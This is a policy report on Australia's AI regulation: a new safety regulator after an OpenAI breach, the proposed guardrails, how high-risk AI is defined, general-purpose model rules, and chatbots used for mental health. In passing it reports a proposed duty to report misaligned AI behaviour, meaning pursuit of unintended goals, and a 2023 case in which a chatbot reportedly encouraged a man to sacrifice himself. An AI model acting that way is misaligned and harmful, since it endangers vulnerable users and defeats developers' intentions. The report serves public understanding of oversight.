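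On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator will be able to penalise AI companies that breach mandatory safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to tell the government quickly about cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute will carry out the checks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. One was to consider a criminal offence that would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and its developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

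The breach probably hastened these measures, but ministers had begun to change their tone in July, before they knew about it. The government was also working on a broader programme. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reported that it plans to put national AI standards into law early in 2027. In September it had begun consulting on proposals for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and for safety conditions on training frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones.

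### How the new duties compare with the guardrails

The announced duties are narrower than the guardrails but stricter in some respects. The guardrails would have covered anyone who developed or deployed high-risk AI, including an employer using the CV tool. The new duties fall mainly on the companies behind powerful models and large data centres, and the employer appears to have none.

Companies covered by the new rules face tougher outside scrutiny. The new regulator will be able to penalise a company that refuses an independent check, whereas guardrail 10 could have let developers assess their own systems. Companies must report cybersecurity incidents to the government, while guardrail 8 would have had deployers report serious failures to the developer. The rapid review also proposed a duty to report misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system pursues something its developer or user did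 not intend.

The possible criminal offence is the largest departure from the Human Technology Institute's proposals. The institute had considered criminal liability for breaching the guardrails and judged it more punitive than necessary, except in very serious cases of defying a regulator or court. But the offence would use the "reasonable steps" standard that the institute had proposed for the guardrails.

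People affected by AI decisions gain less than they would have from the guardrails. Under guardrails 6 and 7, job applicants would have learned that AI had a part in the decision and could have contested it. The nearest replacement is a change to privacy law that takes effect on 10 December 2026. Neely explained that organisations covered by the Privacy Act must then state in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. A rejected applicant could learn from the policy that the employer uses such a program, but the policy alone would not tell her why she was rejected or give her a right to challenge the decision.

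Companies at the frontier get a dedicated regulator, as they would have under a standalone act, while most other users of AI remain under existing laws that the government is amending one at a time. This combination does not match any of the three options from 2024. When journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese gave no direct answer. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the criminal law needed updating. Their response suggests that the government no longer trusts existing law to control the largest developers, but it gives little indication of whether existing law is adequate for recruitment software. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described a committee, due to report on 30 November, with a wide remit to review whether existing laws, including consumer protection,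 are adequate.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find experts who could test models and investigate incidents for the new regulator. Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, but Paterson is not known to have commented on the breach, the regulator or the National AI Plan.

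## Which AI should count as high risk

Under any of the three options, the guardrails would have applied only to high-risk AI, so their reach would have depended on the definition of that term. In its September 2024 paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two ways for AI to qualify. A system with a known or foreseeable use would qualify if that use could cause serious enough harm. A general-purpose model would qualify on the basis of its capabilities, since nobody can foresee all its uses.

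### Six principles for judging a use

The first five principles each describe a kind of harm. Principle (a) concerns human rights. Australia has no federal charter of rights, so the principle refers to the country's own human rights law, which is mostly about discrimination, and to its treaty obligations. It allows justified interference with a right, for example to protect public health. Principle (b) covers physical and mental health and safety. The department gave the example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who were then undertreated.

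Principle (c) covers defamation and legal or similarly significant effects, such as losing access to housing or credit, particularly where people cannot opt out of the system. Principle (d) covers harm to groups, including harm to the collective rights of cultural groups such as First Nations people. Principle (e) covers harm to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law, including harm from deepfakes of election candidates and badly designed automated environmental approvals.

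Almost any tool could harm somebody in one of these ways, so principle (f) also takes into account the severity and extent of the harm. An organisation would consider who and how many people might be affected, how bad and how likely the harm is, and how well its safeguards work. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records is unlikely to qualify as high risk. A rostering system could qualify if it was likely to ignore employees' caring duties and so keep some of them out of work. Facial recognition might qualify if it determines access to a government service, but need not if it unlocks a phone.

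The department set no threshold and gave no formula for weighing the principles against each other, so two careful employers could disagree about whether the same rostering system was high risk. In Swinburne University of Technology's submission, McCosker, Locke and colleagues (2024) supported using principles but thought the proposed ones read more like "a set of issues and potential harms for consideration".

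### Principles or a list

The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants can find recruitment on the list.

The think tank Per Capita wanted that certainty. Its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for a list of high-risk activities "so that there is no confusion or uncertainty", and for similar lists for medium and low risk. The Senate committee that recommended a standalone act also wanted a list of high-risk uses. But a low-risk list would be hard to write because, as the department noted, a system that is nearly harmless in one sector can be dangerous in another. Each entry would have to specify the setting as well as the tool.

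Lists can also be too broad or too narrow. In the 2023 ADM+S submission, Weatherall and colleagues observed that software that assigns exam grades is high-risk, but other software used to process the results may not be. The EU has exceptions for this reason, including for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only improve work a person has already finished. McCosker and colleagues named workplace uses they thought the EU and Canadian lists had missed, such as self-driving forklifts and software that pushes food couriers to ride dangerously. Principles would cover these uses without an amendment.

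The main weakness of principles is that firms apply them to their own products. Weatherall and colleagues warned that whoever is best placed to assess a system may have reasons to understate its risk, especially if a high rating brings heavy duties. The proposals paper did not solve this problem, because the conformity assessment in guardrail 10 applied only to systems already classed as high-risk and would not have caught a firm that wrongly rated its system low. Under a list, the maker of recruitment software would find it harder to deny that its product is high-risk, although it could still try to claim an exception.

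Some evidence suggests that firms do not disclose their risks voluntarily. Paterson and Ananthapadmanaban (2023), in *Data Privacy and Consumer Protection Practices Of Automated Mental Health*, examined 15 leading mental health, wellbeing and mindfulness apps. No provider expressly addressed the ethical risks of using AI, such as bias, and only one discussed equity and diversity on its website. But leaving risks off a website is different from giving a false risk rating, and a legal duty to assess risk might have changed what these firms disclosed.

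Weatherall and colleagues suggested a compromise in which regulations would list uses that are high-risk by default, and a firm could claim a lower rating only by carrying out a risk assessment and keeping it for a possible audit. The law could also require a written classification with reasons, endorsed by a designated person in the organisation. Firms would still rate unlisted uses themselves, including the newest ones, which regulators know least about. McCosker and colleagues would update a list regularly but use it only to illustrate the principles, which would leave firms more room to argue that a use is not high-risk.

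A more radical answer is to take the decision away from firms. Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), proposed borrowing from Australia's gene technology law for AI used in health. That law prohibits work with genetically modified organisms unless it falls into a permitted category, and an independent regulator assesses the risk. This would remove firms' incentive to underrate risk, but far more organisations use AI than modify genes, so the regulator would need a much larger staff or a narrow remit. The gene technology regulator also ignores potential benefits when it analyses risk, which would be a serious omission for a tool that helps people who cannot get an appointment with a psychologist.

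The Gradient Institute objected to the risk-based approach itself in its response to the 2023 discussion paper, arguing that it did not direct controls at the particular risks of each application. A recruitment tool may discriminate and a scan reader may miss a tumour, and rating both "high" does not identify the controls each needs. The institute preferred to deal with such risks through existing sector-specific and general laws, updated where necessary.

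Another flaw in the 2023 discussion paper's tiers was that they counted brief or reversible harm as low risk. Weatherall and colleagues gave the example of welfare payments. A government can restore a payment it stopped by mistake, but by then the recipient may have missed rent and become homeless.

The 2024 proposals partly met these objections. The department dropped the three tiers, looked at specific uses and accepted that the guardrails should be tailored to a system's risks. But it still proposed the same ten headings for every high-risk system and left most of the tailoring for later.

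### The rule for general-purpose models

The Gradient Institute had also complained that the 2023 paper ignored the new dangers of the most capable models. The 2024 paper addressed these dangers by proposing to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, because by the time anyone could foresee a particular harm, it might be too late to prevent it. The department based its definition of a general-purpose model on one in a Canadian bill.

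This rule was broader than the reasoning behind it. The department introduced the category to cover "advanced, highly-capable" models, but the definition sets no minimum level of capability, so it would include a small model that a hobbyist can adapt for several tasks. The department seems to have recognised the problem, since it asked whether to rely instead on a technical threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations, or on the advice of a scientific panel.

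The EU imposes some duties on providers of every general-purpose model, and more if the model poses "systemic risk". The criteria for systemic risk include a model's complexity, its performance on tests and its number of users. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argued that systemic risk is a flexible but uncertain legal category, and that the EU has built the uncertainty into its law instead of resolving it. A computing threshold would be easier to check, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than the harm the model can do.

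McCosker and colleagues did not think general-purpose AI was always high-risk. They would judge the risk by its intended application, its autonomy, the consequences of its actions, and privacy and ethical concerns. They still wanted the guardrails to cover it as a separate category because of its broad capabilities. Their factors are sensible for a hospital choosing a model for diagnosis, but less useful to the model's developer, who may not know it will be used that way.

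The duties announced in November 2026 fall mainly on companies behind powerful models, so more of the idea of regulating models for their capability has carried over than of the six principles.

### A chatbot that becomes a therapist

CHOICE's *Should you trust an AI chatbot with your mental health?* described a woman it called Sarah, who began using ChatGPT in early 2024 for small tasks such as business letters. Later she used it as a "sounding board" between sessions with her psychologist. By the time of the article, she had stopped seeing the psychologist but still used the chatbot. Her use had become riskier even though OpenAI had not sold her anything new.

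If the maker of such a chatbot sells it for writing and research and never mentions mental health, the six principles would still require the maker to consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Use for emotional support was foreseeable by 2024, so principle (b) applies. The department itself cited a Belgian man who reportedly ended his life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to sacrifice himself to stop climate change.

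Under principle (f), the company could say that most conversations are harmless and that its chatbot refers people in crisis to a helpline. But the worst outcome is death, some users are already unwell, and even a small share of a very large number of users is a lot of people. A fair assessment would probably rate the chatbot as high-risk, though the company would make the assessment itself and would have an obvious interest in a different result.

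A list like the EU's would probably not cover the chatbot. In the department's summary of the EU and Canadian lists, one entry covers systems that assess mental state or influence emotions, but that entry comes under biometrics. A chatbot that only processes typed messages uses no biometric data, though one that infers a user's mood from their voice might qualify. If the chatbot isn't covered, the company's main duty under the EU's act would be to tell users they are talking to a machine.

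The list also includes AI-enabled medical devices, but Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, decides what is a medical device by its intended purpose. According to the TGA, a chatbot can qualify if its maker intends it for therapy. A chatbot sold for writing letters would not qualify, even if many people confided in it. The TGA also excludes some digital mental health tools that are based on established clinical guidelines, so even an app sold as therapy may not be covered. The Medical Republic's *Digital mental health tools in TGA crosshairs* quoted TGA official Tracey Duffy as saying that excluded products generally have another form of oversight or are very low risk.

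A list could cover Sarah's chatbot if it defined products by what they do rather than how their makers describe them. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, an academic commentary, argues for regulating language models as medical devices when they provide therapy-like functions. Regulators would then have to decide when a sympathetic conversation counts as therapy.

The general-purpose rule gives the clearest result because it would have covered the model behind the chatbot before Sarah typed anything personal. The developer could not have avoided the guardrails by rating the model low-risk. But the rule does not specify mental health as the danger, so a developer might test thoroughly whether the model helps with cyberattacks and never test what happens when a lonely person talks to the chatbot every night for months. If the government had chosen a computing threshold, a companion app built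 on a smaller model could have escaped the rule, even if its users were equally vulnerable.

### Paterson on risk and vulnerability

Paterson has published no known comment on the six principles, the choice between principles and a list, or the general-purpose rule, but she has criticised how regulators classify mental health apps. In *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, Paterson (2025) wrote that medicines regulators, including Australia's, "commonly class such products as low risk" and so regulate them only lightly. She saw "powerfully persuasive reasons" for more legal and ethical scrutiny. The apps' clinical benefits are still unproven, they collect sensitive data, and a user may have a mental health crisis while relying on one. She told CHOICE that people could be harmed or pay for something of little use "because it's just not tested".

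Her review of the 15 apps supports this. Paterson and Ananthapadmanaban found that most of the studies the apps cited were positive, but some were short and some were by researchers who worked for the provider. Almost all the apps used manipulative design to sell subscriptions or discourage people from cancelling. One, Sensa, asked new users about their mental health and used the answers to target them with plans and discounts. Its emails referred to the part of the reader that was "screaming for a break".

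Vulnerability was one of the two grounds on which Paterson and Maker justified stronger consumer protection, but it has a smaller place in the proposed definition. It appears mainly under principle (f), where the department gives examples such as women and culturally diverse communities. Someone going through a bad month may belong to none of these groups and still be the person a chatbot is most likely to harm.

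Paterson also doubted that disclosure is enough. People attributed feelings to ELIZA, an early chatbot, even after being told it was a computer program. Others trust AI too much because they know it is AI and credit it with superhuman insight. She asked whether AI should take part in such intimate conversations at all, but she did not propose a ban. She thought the usual objection to bans, that they are paternalistic, is weaker when people do not understand the technology or have little choice about using it.

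Her article covers AI companions and apps sold for mental health, but not general-purpose chatbots like Sarah's. Her 2026 book covers general-purpose chatbots as well, according to its publisher.

McCosker and colleagues wanted a ban, backed by criminal penalties, on AI that manipulates people by exploiting their vulnerability, including their mental health. Paterson thought existing law already generally prohibits businesses from deliberately manipulating consumers in a vulnerable state. But she acknowledged that it may be hard under consumer law to separate permissible persuasion from manipulation when a machine can respond to a person's emotions.
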